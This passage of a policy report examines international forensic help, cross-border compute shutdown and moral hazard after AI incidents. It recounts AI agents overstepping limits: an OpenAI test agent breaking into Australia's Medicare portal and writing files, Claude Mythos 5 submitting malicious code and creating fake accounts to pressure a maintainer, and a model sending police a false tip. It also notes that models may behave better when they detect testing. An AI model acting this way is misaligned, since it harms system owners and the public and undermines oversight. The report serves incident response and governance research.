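Emergency teams have much less experience with faults that come from the behaviour of an AI model. Teams can use a fingerprint to confirm that two countries have the same model file, but the model may still behave differently in each. The agent that cancels appointments in A may work correctly in a country with different booking software. Teams would have to exchange descriptions of behaviour instead, such as a cancellation followed within seconds by a new booking from another patient's account. They have no common format for these descriptions that is as simple as a list of network addresses.

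Repairs are also harder to check. A PHP operator can look up the version number and know that the two flaws are gone. The company in B might change the agent's instructions, block certain actions or retrain the model, and A would need new tests to see whether the repair had worked.

An embargo might also fail sooner. Attackers needed considerable skill to exploit the PHP flaws, so operators had some time after the leak. If a single sentence in ordinary English could make an agent misbehave, anyone who saw that sentence could use it. A would have to warn other hospitals without telling them exactly what to look for, and some would probably ignore such a vague warning.

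A would also lack an advantage that Costa Rica, Albania and Montenegro had in 2022. They owned the damaged computers, so they could let foreign specialists examine them. A could give specialists access to every hospital server, but they would see only the cancellations arriving, not the instructions that caused them.

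## Forensic and technical help after an AI incident

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing internally broke into a health statistics website run by the Australian government. The government did not know about it for almost twelve weeks. The break-in did little damage, but there is an unusually full public record of what a government can and cannot find out alone after a foreign company's AI system has been on its servers.

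### The Medicare portal breach

The government agency Services Australia is responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Its Medicare Statistics Reporting Service gave researchers and the public total figures for health spending and drug subsidies. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, had asked an experimental model how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in the state of Victoria, and meant it to answer from published statistics. The model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

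Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. Between about four and five in the morning, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal and found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program's files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

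OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only because of another one. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. It then searched the records of billions of earlier training and test runs for other victims, and its security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August.

Four weeks later, at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox for security tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message on Friday afternoon, during a daily check. They began testing whether the flaw was real on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

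Those nine days attracted much of the criticism but were the shortest of the three delays. OpenAI took about 54 days to record the break-in and another 29 to tell Australia. A team of foreign specialists on permanent standby could not have helped during those 83 days, because nobody in Australia knew there was anything to investigate. A reporting deadline might have shortened the second delay. Fortune (2026) notes that EU law gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days for the worst ones, while no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents.

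### Agreed facts and open disputes

OpenAI and the Australian government agree that the agent entered a non-public part of the service, that OpenAI had not told it to, and that there is no evidence it saw anyone's medical records. They also agree that OpenAI reported the incident badly. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October.

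The first public dispute was about whether the agent had written anything to the server. Albanese said it had when he announced the breach on 24 September. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's published account did not support this. OpenAI's email of 10 September largely settles the matter, because it mentioned the test file. OpenAI's apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), publicly acknowledged that the model had written files.

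OpenAI's changing account of credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to a system, is more worrying. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed any. Its apology 18 days later, much of which Gibson (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between. But anyone at Services Australia who relied on the first message had less reason to change the passwords, so a developer's summary is a poor substitute for the underlying records.

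The apology also covered three other public bodies. At two of them, it is harder to say whether the models did anything forbidden, because OpenAI can describe what its models did but only the systems' owners can say what they meant to allow. In Victoria, OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey totals from the health department's reporting system. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this information should have been accessible. In New South Wales, the model used credentials supplied by the crime statistics bureau's public mapping tool and received internal settings and logs.

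*OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, dates the breach to 18 July. This is probably a mistake for 18 June, which was still the date in California when the agent got in.

The most recent official findings come from the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which the prime minister's department carried out with five other agencies. The government accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November, but at first published only the recommendations and not the findings. The review describes OpenAI as constructive after its first contact but judges the timing and method of that contact inadequate. It also finds that the government's procedures suited malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise an incident of this kind, and that officials did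 not consider the incident's wider importance early on because they were unsure whether it was new.

Because the agencies were partly reviewing themselves, their admission of weakness is more believable than their praise for the existing procedures against hackers. The recommendations are that the government consider compulsory reporting within a fixed time, but they do not create a duty to report. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), an article on a site that tracks AI incidents, reports that the government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027 and that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the breach.

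### Five forensic steps

An investigation like this one has five main steps. The affected state can start most of them but can finish very few without help.

| Step | What the affected state can do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the server logs | Copy the logs and disks of its own machines | A warning that says which machines and dates matter |
| Obtain the agent's activity records | Ask for them | The developer's consent, or an order from the home state |
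| Match the logs with the records | Compare times, addresses and commands once it has both | Someone who can explain the model's behaviour |
| Check for other victims | Search its own networks for the same traces | A search by the developer of everything its agents did |
| Confirm that the activity has stopped | Close the flaw and watch for new traffic | Proof that the developer has stopped or confined the agent |

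Preserving the logs is inexpensive, but it has to happen before the server deletes them. OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the break-in. If the portal had kept its logs for only 60 days, the evidence would have been deleted before anyone in Australia knew to save it. A state can prepare by keeping logs for longer and storing copies on a separate machine, where an intruder cannot alter them.

A server's logs record the requests it received, but usually not who sent them or why. OpenAI's agents used outside browsing and download services to collect some of the figures they took from the Institute of Health and Welfare, so the institute's logs would probably show the addresses of those services and nothing connecting the visits to OpenAI. The missing information is in the agents' activity records, which contain the original question about skin medicines, each command the agents sent, and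 what came back.

Investigators match the portal's log to the agent's records by time. If the log shows a command arriving at 4.31 and the agent's records show it sending the same command at 4.31, the agent accounts for that entry. If a command in the agent's records is missing from the log, the command may have failed or someone may have deleted the entry. The most alarming result would be a suspicious command in the log that the agent never sent. Anyone could use the flaw in the portal without a password, so a human hacker could have used it too. Australia could rule that out only by setting aside everything the agent had done and checking whether anything suspicious remained.

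The developer's explanation made a large difference. OpenAI told Services Australia about the flaw on 10 September, and the agency's staff had confirmed it by 15 September. But ABC News reports Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, as saying that officials felt sure they understood the agent's actions only after OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. Australia has capable people of its own at its national cyber agency, its AI safety institute and Services Australia's round-the-clock security centre.

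Checking for other victims depends even more on the developer. Australia could search its own government's servers, but only OpenAI could search the billions of runs in which its agents might have visited someone else's, and that search was slow and expensive. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) links to its earlier reports that OpenAI had notified Australia about a sixth government site and put the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at more than $500,000 a day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the same inquiry that it had reviewed its own transcripts and found no unauthorised dealings with Australian government systems, but Australia had no independent way to check this.

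The last step is partly ordinary repair work. Services Australia did this without foreign specialists, closing the portal and moving the data to more secure systems. OpenAI added network restrictions and monitoring to its research systems. The government can confirm that its own portal is safe, but it has to trust OpenAI about the changes to its research systems.

This was an easy case in several respects. OpenAI had built the model, was running it and held all the records, and it came forward voluntarily. The agent had finished months earlier, so nobody was losing anything while officials waited for a briefing. In the hospital case, a twelve-day wait for an explanation would be a disaster. If a stranger were running an open-weights model, there might be no company to explain what had happened.

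### A British test that went wrong

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left the model's internet access on and its safeguards against hacking off. It reports that no harm resulted.

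The institute first disclosed the incident on 4 August, according to the law firm Sibenco. The institute and Anthropic then investigated separately, and both published their results in October.

An investigator with access to the model can also replay an incident by giving the model the same task again and changing one detail at a time. Logs might show that a model attacked a real project, but not whether it had mistaken the project for part of the exercise. To find out, the investigator can tell the model plainly that the target is real and see whether it attacks less often. However, a model that detects it is being tested might behave better than it otherwise would. It can also act differently each time it receives the same instructions, so the investigator has to run the replay many times. The results show how often the model behaves a certain way, but they don't settle what happened in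 the original incident.

The institute and Anthropic both had their own work to defend, since the institute had set up the test and Anthropic had built the model. Publishing two accounts lets outsiders check them for disagreements, which Australia could not do while it had only OpenAI's version.

The institute was well placed to investigate because it had run the test itself. It knew the instructions and set-up and had access to the model. Australia could not have replayed the Medicare breach without OpenAI, because the company had never released the model involved. A safety institute lent to an affected state would therefore be much more useful if the developer also lent it a copy of the version involved, on a closed network, with the original instructions.

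Sometimes a third organisation holds part of the evidence. Willison (2026), a programmer who lists accidental cyberattacks by AI models, quotes OpenAI's account of a test by the security firm Irregular. Irregular invented a target for an OpenAI model to break into, but the target's name matched a real web address. The test was also connected to the internet by mistake, and the model attacked the real website. The website's owner might need records from both companies and might not have heard of either.

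### American guidance and the measurement of capacity

In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test advanced AI agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the agencies distinguish a control incident from an ordinary cyberattack. In a control incident, an agent breaks through limits set by its operator by taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. The definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company but excludes those caused mainly by an outsider feeding the agent malicious instructions.

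The practices ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause, and strengthen their controls before switching the system back on. A company that did all this would have most of what an affected state needs from it. The agencies also want to hear about near misses, which they define as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

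The guidance has two limits for a foreign government. First, it covers training and testing, so it would have applied to the Medicare breach but would not apply to the agent in the hospital case, which is already on sale. Second, its reporting channels lead to the three American agencies, so if OpenAI reported an incident in Australia to CISA, Australia would still have to rely on CISA or the company to pass on the report.

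Being in the same country does not guarantee a quick warning either. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. It took about as long to notice as OpenAI had with the Medicare breach. Better monitoring by developers would help both foreign and domestic victims, probably more than any arrangement between governments could.

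There seems to be no published measure of how well countries could investigate an AI incident, such as how many people they could assign or how many cases they could handle at once. Figures for ordinary cybersecurity are a weak substitute. ANAO, Australia's national audit office, reports that 82 per cent of the central government bodies it covers said in 2022–23 that they had a plan for responding to incidents. The bodies assessed themselves, and the figure doesn't show whether their plans were suitable. Services Australia had agreed to ten of the auditors' recommendations on managing cyber incidents, but OpenAI's email still went unread for a day and a half.

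A timed drill would be more informative. An examiner could send an agency a realistic message from a foreign AI developer and measure how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to act. In September 2026, reaching such a person took up to nine days. The examiner could also ask which developers have agreed to share activity records, and whether anyone in the government has practised reading them.

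### How this help compares with an emergency loan

Emergency lending depends on a supply of money that can grow immediately, a test of who qualifies, collateral, a price, and a promise that people believe in advance. Forensic help, which consists of specialists and records, differs from emergency lending most in its supply.

The number of specialists cannot grow during an emergency, and the people who best understand the model are already busy with the company's own investigation. In September OpenAI's staff had to search old runs, brief officials in Canberra and deal with several other Australian bodies. Software can do part of the work. OpenAI must have used it for most of its search, because no team could read billions of runs by hand. AI systems could probably help governments read activity records too, though a government might not want to use a company's own model to investigate that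 company.

Records are much more like a central bank's dollars. The holder can copy them in minutes at almost no cost and send them to Canberra, Melbourne and Sydney on the same afternoon. But only the holder can do this, and it has to agree. Records from an unreleased model might reveal how the company trains its systems, and a specialist would have to remove those parts first, so even records can be slow to arrive if nobody has decided in advance what to leave out.

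Central banks check borrowers, and CERTs use signed messages to check who is asking for help. In the Australian case, the developer, OpenAI, made the first contact, so Services Australia instead had to establish whether a message in a public inbox was genuine. With a named contact there and a way to prove its identity, OpenAI could have enabled staff to start work on the server the same morning.

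A company that shares records has no collateral and can easily regret its candour. The Australian broadcaster ABC obtained OpenAI's email of 10 September, and in November the government released many other messages about the breach after a senator asked for them. Parliament had good reason to want them, since they revealed delays by both the government and the company. But as Hoefer points out, a candid incident report also helps anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the company, and lawyers may advise the next developer to write less. The Australian review suggests protecting such disclosures with rules like those that already restrict how agencies may use what companies tell them about cyberattacks. Those protections would have to leave victims free to prove their case with other evidence, or companies could block a claim by reporting promptly.

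OpenAI paid for its own search and offered the briefing for free. When a developer caused the problem, a provider would have little reason to charge the affected state. It would make more sense to bill the developer for any specialists that a third country lends, but that works only if the developer can pay and someone with authority over it is willing to collect.

The weakest part is the promise of help. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its first email and provided both, but Australia had no agreement that entitled it to either. The review recommends exchanging staff with AI companies and working with a task force that OpenAI has set up in Australia. It also calls for the companies to do more of their research and safety work in the country, partly to give the government more leverage over them. Australia is rich enough to attract them, but a small country would find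 this harder and might get further by joining its neighbours in asking for one agreement that covers them all.

Even with an agreement on records, the developer would still control the model. Services Australia could close its own portal in September, but if the agent had still been running, the agency could not have switched it off.

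## Shutting down computing across borders

A company can stop an AI model on its own servers within minutes, but perhaps nobody can stop it once strangers have copied it onto thousands of private machines.

### Three places where a model can run

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | By what order | How fast | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own systems | The developer | Its own decision, or an order from the home state | Minutes after the decision | Anything from one customer's account to every product that uses the model |
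| Rented servers in a third country | The customer renting them, or the cloud company | The rental contract, or an order from the host state | Hours if the cloud company agrees, days or more if it goes to court | The customer's other work, and other customers' work if someone cuts off the whole building |
| Scattered machines with open or stolen weights | Each machine's owner or internet provider | A separate order in each country | Weeks for most machines, perhaps never for all | Whatever else the owners use the machines for |

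The speeds are rough estimates, and they assume that somebody has already found the right machines.

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can refuse some customer requests and answer others. In the hospital case, the company in Country B could withdraw the agent's permission to cancel appointments and leave the rest of its service running. Switching off the underlying model would be much less precise, because it could also disable other products that depend on the model, including some that hospitals use.

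The company rents its servers in Country C, but it can still shut the agent down remotely from B. C's authorities matter if the company refuses, or if a customer is running a separate copy that the company does not control. The cloud provider can then suspend that customer's account. But cloud customers often set up their software to restart automatically on other machines, sometimes in another country. If an order halts only the machines in C, the agent could restart in Country D within minutes, so C and D would have to act together.

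Once the weights are public or stolen, the developer cannot recall the copies. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider shutdown fairly straightforward while a dangerous system is confined to data centres, which investigators might find from its internet addresses. They doubt that shutdown is technically feasible if the system has spread to personal computers. They list last resorts for further research, including turning off parts of the electricity grid and using weapons that disable electronics over a wide area. In the hospital case, either would do far more damage than the agent. More usefully, they suggest that cloud companies and online banks check customers' identities strictly, which would make it harder for a runaway system to rent more computers.

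### What an affected state can do alone

An affected state can block access from its own territory. In December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began producing thousands of nonconsensual sexual images an hour, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026). Some of the images showed children. Malaysia's communications regulator sent formal notices to xAI and the social network X on 3 and 8 January 2026, TechNode Global (2026) reports. X's replies dealt mainly with how users could report images. The regulator found them insufficient and blocked Grok on 11 January.

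Indonesia had blocked Grok the day before, and the Philippines announced a ban on 15 January. Trajano (2026) explains in *Grok* that these governments could act quickly because they already had the legal powers and experience to block pornography and gambling sites. A government that has never blocked a website would probably take longer.

The Malaysian block worked through the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use to find each other. Users could get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another country. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* quotes a post from Grok's account that called the block "pretty lightweight" and easy to bypass.

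The blocks still gave the two governments some bargaining power. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, two days after X promised at a meeting to follow Malaysian law, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Access to Grok on X restored* (2026). Indonesia lifted its ban around the start of February, after X described new safeguards, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). In early 2026, California's attorney general also sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images, and French authorities raided X's Paris offices in February, after both blocks had ended. According to Just Security, xAI stopped the images only in places where they were illegal.

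Richer countries have stronger powers over foreign companies, though these take longer to use. Under British law, the regulator can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, in the most serious cases a court can order payment firms and advertisers to stop serving a platform, or internet providers to block it. Ofcom notes that the law protects only people in Britain.

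Country A's hospitals control the system that the agent is trying to enter, so they can refuse the agent's traffic directly. This gives A an advantage over Malaysia, where Grok's users wanted access and so had a reason to evade the block. An agent that uses outside browsing services, as OpenAI's did in Australia, might still reach the hospitals' system. A more reliable defence would be an automatic circuit breaker, which Barnett and colleagues recommend for power grids, stock markets and other complex systems. The booking system could suspend all online cancellations when they reach, say, ten times the usual rate. Patients would have to cancel by telephone for a while, but A could do this without anyone's permission.

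### The closure of BCCI in July 1991

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had about 380 offices in nearly 70 countries. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its senior managers worked in Abu Dhabi, and Abu Dhabi's ruler and government were its main owners. On 24 June 1991 the Bank of England received a draft report from the accountants Price Waterhouse that alleged widespread fraud and false accounts. *The Insolvency Liquidation of a Multinational Bank* (1992), a BIS study for bank supervisors, describes how the authorities closed BCCI eleven days later.

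The Bank of England first consulted a few of BCCI's other supervisors, and they agreed to act together. They had no shared legal power, so each prepared an order under its own law for Friday 5 July. Luxembourg's regulator asked a court to suspend the bank's payments, and the suspension took effect automatically once the bank had been notified. An English court appointed provisional liquidators, and the governor of the Cayman Islands appointed a receiver. The banking superintendents of New York and California took possession of BCCI's offices in their states.

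British officials entered BCCI's London headquarters shortly after noon and sent the staff home. Authorities in eight other countries made similar moves, and together they took control of more than three-quarters of the bank's $20 billion in assets, according to Time's *Scandal Tying an Octopus in Knots*. Luxembourg's regulator then told the supervisors of the bank's branches in other countries what had happened and asked them to do the same.

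Secrecy mattered because anyone who heard early could have withdrawn money at the expense of other depositors, especially if some branches had stayed open longer than others. But secrecy also caused problems. Hong Kong's banking commissioner had only two hours' notice of the announcement and tried unsuccessfully to have it delayed or reworded. BCCI's Hong Kong subsidiary was a separate company, and the commissioner let it open on Saturday while much of the group was closed. The regulators apparently didn't tell Abu Dhabi in advance. MEED's *Big bills still to be paid* reports that money from Abu Dhabi was on its way to the bank on the day it closed.

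The timing cost some other banks money, because they had paid BCCI their side of a currency trade and never received the other side. The BIS study suggests that supervisors should be able to close a bank outside business hours to reduce this risk. An AI service runs at all hours, but officials could still choose a time when few people depend on it, if the shutdown can safely wait.

Afterwards, critics in the British Parliament argued that the Bank of England had acted too late, and also that it should have given the owners a chance to restructure BCCI (Hansard, 1991). A government that shuts down an AI system should expect both complaints. Eleven days would be far too long in the hospital case, so governments would have to draft the orders before any incident.

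### The Emotet takedown of January 2021

Emotet was malicious software whose operators sold access to the computers it infected. Other criminals used that access to steal data or install ransomware. Investigators found about 1.6 million computers that it appeared to have infected between April 2020 and January 2021. Several hundred servers around the world controlled them.

Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, coordinated the operation against Emotet, which involved authorities from eight countries. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) lists both police and prosecutors for most of these countries. Prosecutors were involved because the police needed legal authority for what they did to the servers. *Emotet Takedown* (2021), an article by the security company LIFARS, adds that the authorities kept the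 plan strictly secret until it was complete. A warning would have given the criminals time to move the infected computers to new servers.

The police used Emotet's own update system. Infected computers regularly downloaded new versions of the program from the control servers. Police replaced the program on servers in their own countries with a file they had written, and the computers downloaded it at the next update. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, the file stopped the criminals from communicating with the computers but did not remove other malware already on them. The FBI also warned more than 20 American hosting companies and authorities in more than 50 countries about compromised addresses, and CERTs helped notify victims.

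Security specialists quoted by SC Media warned at the time that the effects of such takedowns vary. Emotet returned in November 2021, after about ten months. The interruption was still worthwhile, and an affected state might need only a few days to repair its own systems.

The same method could stop an AI agent whose copies regularly fetch instructions or updates from a central server. It would not work on open-weight models, because a downloaded model can run without contacting a server. Secrecy would be less useful against a faulty commercial product than against criminals. The company in B has no reason to move its agent to hidden servers, and its customers would benefit from a warning before the service stops.

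### When a shutdown is worth its cost

Suppose the faulty agent has spread to hospitals in many countries. Shutting it down would cost $50 million, all of it in Country B. If the alarm is real, the shutdown would prevent $2 billion of harm, and if the alarm is false, it would prevent nothing. These figures are invented, but they show why governments might disagree. If p is the chance that the alarm is real, a shutdown is worth its cost to the world as a whole when, in millions of dollars,

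p × 2,000 > 50

which means that p is above 2.5 per cent. At exactly that chance, 39 out of 40 shutdowns would turn out to be unnecessary. The policy would still make sense, but ministers would find it hard to defend after the first few false alarms.

B bears the whole cost but would suffer only a tenth of the harm, or $200 million. It gains from a shutdown only when

p × 200 > 50

so it waits until the chance is above 25 per cent. Suppose the chance is 10 per cent. The shutdown would prevent an expected $200 million of harm across all the countries, but B would be spending $50 million to save itself an expected $20 million.

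The other affected states have the opposite bias. They lose nothing in a shutdown, so they gain from asking for one however unlikely the danger is. B knows this and has good reason to discount their warnings.

Compensation can correct both biases. If the other states pay $45 million of the cost, B weighs its remaining $5 million against $200 million of harm, and they weigh their $45 million against $1.8 billion. Both sides then want to stop the agent when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 2.5 per cent. The others have to pay whether or not the alarm proves real. If they refunded the full $50 million, but only after false alarms, B would lose nothing from a mistaken shutdown and would gain from acting on even the weakest alarm.

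Countries could manage without payments if they took turns as the home state. Suppose ten countries share the harm equally, and over several years each is the home state for one alarm with a 10 per cent chance of being real. If they all wait for a 25 per cent chance, none acts, and each expects to lose $200 million. If they agree in advance to act above 2.5 per cent, each pays $50 million once and avoids that loss. But if B were the home state all ten times, it would pay $500 million to avoid an expected loss of $200 million. A country with most of the leading developers would therefore want compensation.

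Liability could also lower the threshold for a shutdown in B by leading its companies to act before they are ordered to. A developer that bore the $50 million cost, and would otherwise have to pay for half of all the harm, would stop its agent once the probability of harm exceeded 5 per cent. A narrower shutdown would also lower the threshold. If blocking only the agent's cancellations cost $5 million and prevented the same harm, B would act above 2.5 per cent without any compensation.

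Sometimes it is better to investigate before shutting down. Suppose the $2 billion of harm would build up evenly over 40 hours and there is a 10 per cent chance that the alarm is real. An immediate shutdown costs $50 million. Waiting costs an expected $5 million an hour in harm, plus an expected $5 million for the shutdown, which would happen only if the alarm proved real. Waiting is therefore cheaper if a team can give a definite answer in less than nine hours, which is a good reason to arrange forensic support and shutdown together.

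### Technical readiness and official promises

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. Their 2025 paper grades how ready the technology for this is. It gives high grades to tracking chip sales, inspecting data centres and restricting computing there, for example with kill switches. It gives a medium grade to protecting model weights from theft, and low grades to chips that can report their own location, usage limits built into chips, and monitoring home computers.

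These judgements from July 2025 are preliminary, and the paper is mainly about stopping AI development, with emergencies covered in an appendix. But the judgements broadly match the three cases in the table. A government already has the technology to shut down a data centre it has identified, but not to deal with scattered copies.

China's written emergency framework is more developed than most. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that the country's general emergency law has four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. The September 2025 guide for generative AI applies these phases to companies that offer AI services. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. A company could use the severity levels to decide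 in advance what to switch off in each kind of emergency.

China also makes providers register many public AI services before release, which should help officials find the right company quickly. But Zhang and colleagues think preparation for catastrophes is still underdeveloped, because current rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend that developers commit in advance to specific safeguards for when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. If an incident affected another state, Chinese officials would probably know how to stop a service in China, but the framework would not oblige them to.

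In the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, AI developers jointly committed to "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The commitment includes training and internal use, so it would apply to an agent like the one that entered Australia's Medicare portal during an internal test. It would not cover copies of open weights on other people's machines, though the developers acknowledge the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards.

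The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including Britain, France, Japan, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google, Meta or xAI.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the declaration lacks means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The criticism is fair on shutdown. The developers promise to be able to stop their models, but the declaration does not specify how dangerous a situation must be before they do so, how quickly they must act, or which government can insist. The governments recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including across borders. If they pass such laws, liability might do more than the promise to make companies act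 quickly.

### Why a shutdown is not a loan

A central bank lends its own money to a borrower who has asked for it and must repay it. In a compute shutdown, the government of state C orders a company to stop using its computers, for the benefit of people in state A. The company did not ask for this and may object. State A receives nothing that it could return to C.

The IMF can run short of money, but C can order ten shutdowns in a day without using up its power to order more. However, C's authority ends at its border, and if it refuses to help, other states cannot make up for that by shutting down more computing on their own territory. An international body could hold shutdown powers in advance only if its members gave it legal authority over companies on their territory, which would be a much greater concession than paying a quota.

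The test for who qualifies for help also changes. A lender asks whether the borrower is financially sound, but a badly governed country needs a dangerous agent stopped as much as a well-governed one does. C should ask how strong the evidence is, how much harm is likely, and whether a narrower order would be enough. Imposing policy conditions on A would make little sense, beyond requiring it to share its evidence and perhaps pay part of the cost.

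The company that has to shut down needs protection against loss, because the alarm may be false. The shutdown order could expire after 48 hours unless a court in C renewed it, much as a swap ends on a fixed date. The company could argue its case before the court, and it would not need A's agreement to restart.

The closer financial comparison is therefore with supervisors closing a bank, as they did with BCCI. Emergency lending is still a useful model for the compensation. A standing fund could pay the cloud company within a day and later recover the money from the developer or the affected states, so C's officials could sign the order before settling who pays.

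## Moral hazard and precedent

If a provider stands ready to rescue countries from AI incidents, governments and companies may do less to prevent them. This moral hazard is a good reason not to offer help only if four things are true:

1. The people who decide how much care to take expect help.
2. The help reduces the loss that they themselves would bear.
3. They take less care as a result.
4. The extra incidents do more harm than the help prevents.

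### What free help does to care

Suppose a hospital group in Country A uses an AI agent to manage its appointments. Each year there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent will cause an incident costing the group $100 million. For $4 million a year, the group can restrict what the agent may do and keep spare staff who can take over from it. These precautions cut the chance of an incident to 4 per cent. A provider of emergency help can halve the loss from an incident, at a cost of $30 million each time. These figures are invented, and the table gives the expected cost per year in millions of dollars.

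| Arrangement | Cost to the group without care | Cost to the group with care | What the group chooses | Total cost, including the provider's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 10 | 8 | Care | 8 |
| Free help | 5 | 6 | No care | 8 |
| The group pays for the help | 8 | 7.2 | Care | 7.2 |

Once an incident has happened, help is worth giving, because $30 million of work prevents $50 million of harm. But if help is free, the group saves money by dropping care, which cuts its own cost from $6 million to $5 million a year. Without the provider, the group would pay $8 million a year. With free help the total is still $8 million, because the provider spends an expected $3 million a year. If the group has to pay for the help, care is worthwhile again and the total falls to $7.2 million.

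The group takes care only if an incident would cost it more than about $67 million, since 6 per cent of that is $4 million. With help, an incident costs it $50 million, so a fee of $17 million per incident would be enough to make it take care again. A yearly membership fee would not work, because the group would pay the same amount however careless it was.

Whether help is worthwhile despite moral hazard also depends on how much it costs. If the provider could do the same work for $20 million, free help would bring the total down to $7 million, even though the group had stopped taking care. At $40 million, the total would rise to $9 million.

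### Who would take less care

The moral hazard argument applies best to organisations that deploy AI, because they choose their own safeguards and suffer much of the damage when those fail. If they expected help, they would probably cut precautions that are useful only in an emergency, such as spare staff, stored logs or a contract with a private response firm. But a small clinic could not count on help from a provider with few specialists, and a large hospital group would lose half of what was at stake even with help. The managers might also lose their jobs.

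Developers are in a different position. In the original hospital case, the company in Country B decides how carefully to test its agent, while patients and hospitals in Country A suffer the harm. If they cannot sue the company, rescuing them saves it very little, so it has hardly any reason to take less care. But it already had too little reason to take care. If the company could spend the $4 million on care but bore none of the loss, it would spend nothing with or without free help, and the help would cut the expected total from $10 million a year to $8 million.

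In practice, developers bear some of the burden of an incident. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI had to search its old records, apologise and send staff to brief officials. A rescue might shorten the bad publicity, but it would not spare a developer most of this work.

Country A's government decides whether to pay for an incident team and whether to make companies keep logs. It might do less of both if it could call in foreign specialists, but a government with few powerful allies could not be sure of getting them, as the countries without swap lines found. Ministers would still be blamed for the cancelled appointments. After its 1997 rescue, South Korea built up its reserves so that it would not need the IMF again, whereas moral hazard predicts that a rescued country will take fewer precautions.

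Some evidence does suggest moral hazard. *IMF Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Lee and Shin, 2004) describes a study by Gai and Taylor, who found that countries used IMF programmes more after the Fund introduced two arrangements for larger rescues. The increase was greatest among countries whose troubles were most likely to spread. But the IMF introduced the arrangements because crises had become more dangerous, so these countries may simply have needed more help.

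Country B's government may be the party most likely to become careless, because it decides how strictly to regulate the developer, while most of the harm may fall abroad. If a provider quickly repaired the damage in Country A, B would face less diplomatic pressure to tighten its rules.

### Evidence from Russia's default

Most of the financial evidence concerns private investors who lend to governments. If they expect the IMF to rescue a country in trouble, they may lend to it too cheaply. Economists look for this in the spread, the extra interest a government pays compared with a very safe borrower. Roughly,

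spread = θ × (1 − λ)

where θ is the chance of a crisis and λ is the share of their money that investors expect to recover if one happens. Suppose the chance is 5 per cent in one country and 15 per cent in another, and investors expect to lose 60 per cent of their money in a crisis. The spreads are 3 and 9 percentage points. If investors expect a rescue to cut their loss to 20 per cent, the spreads fall to 1 and 3 points. Investors then charge both countries less, and the difference in risk between them affects the price less.

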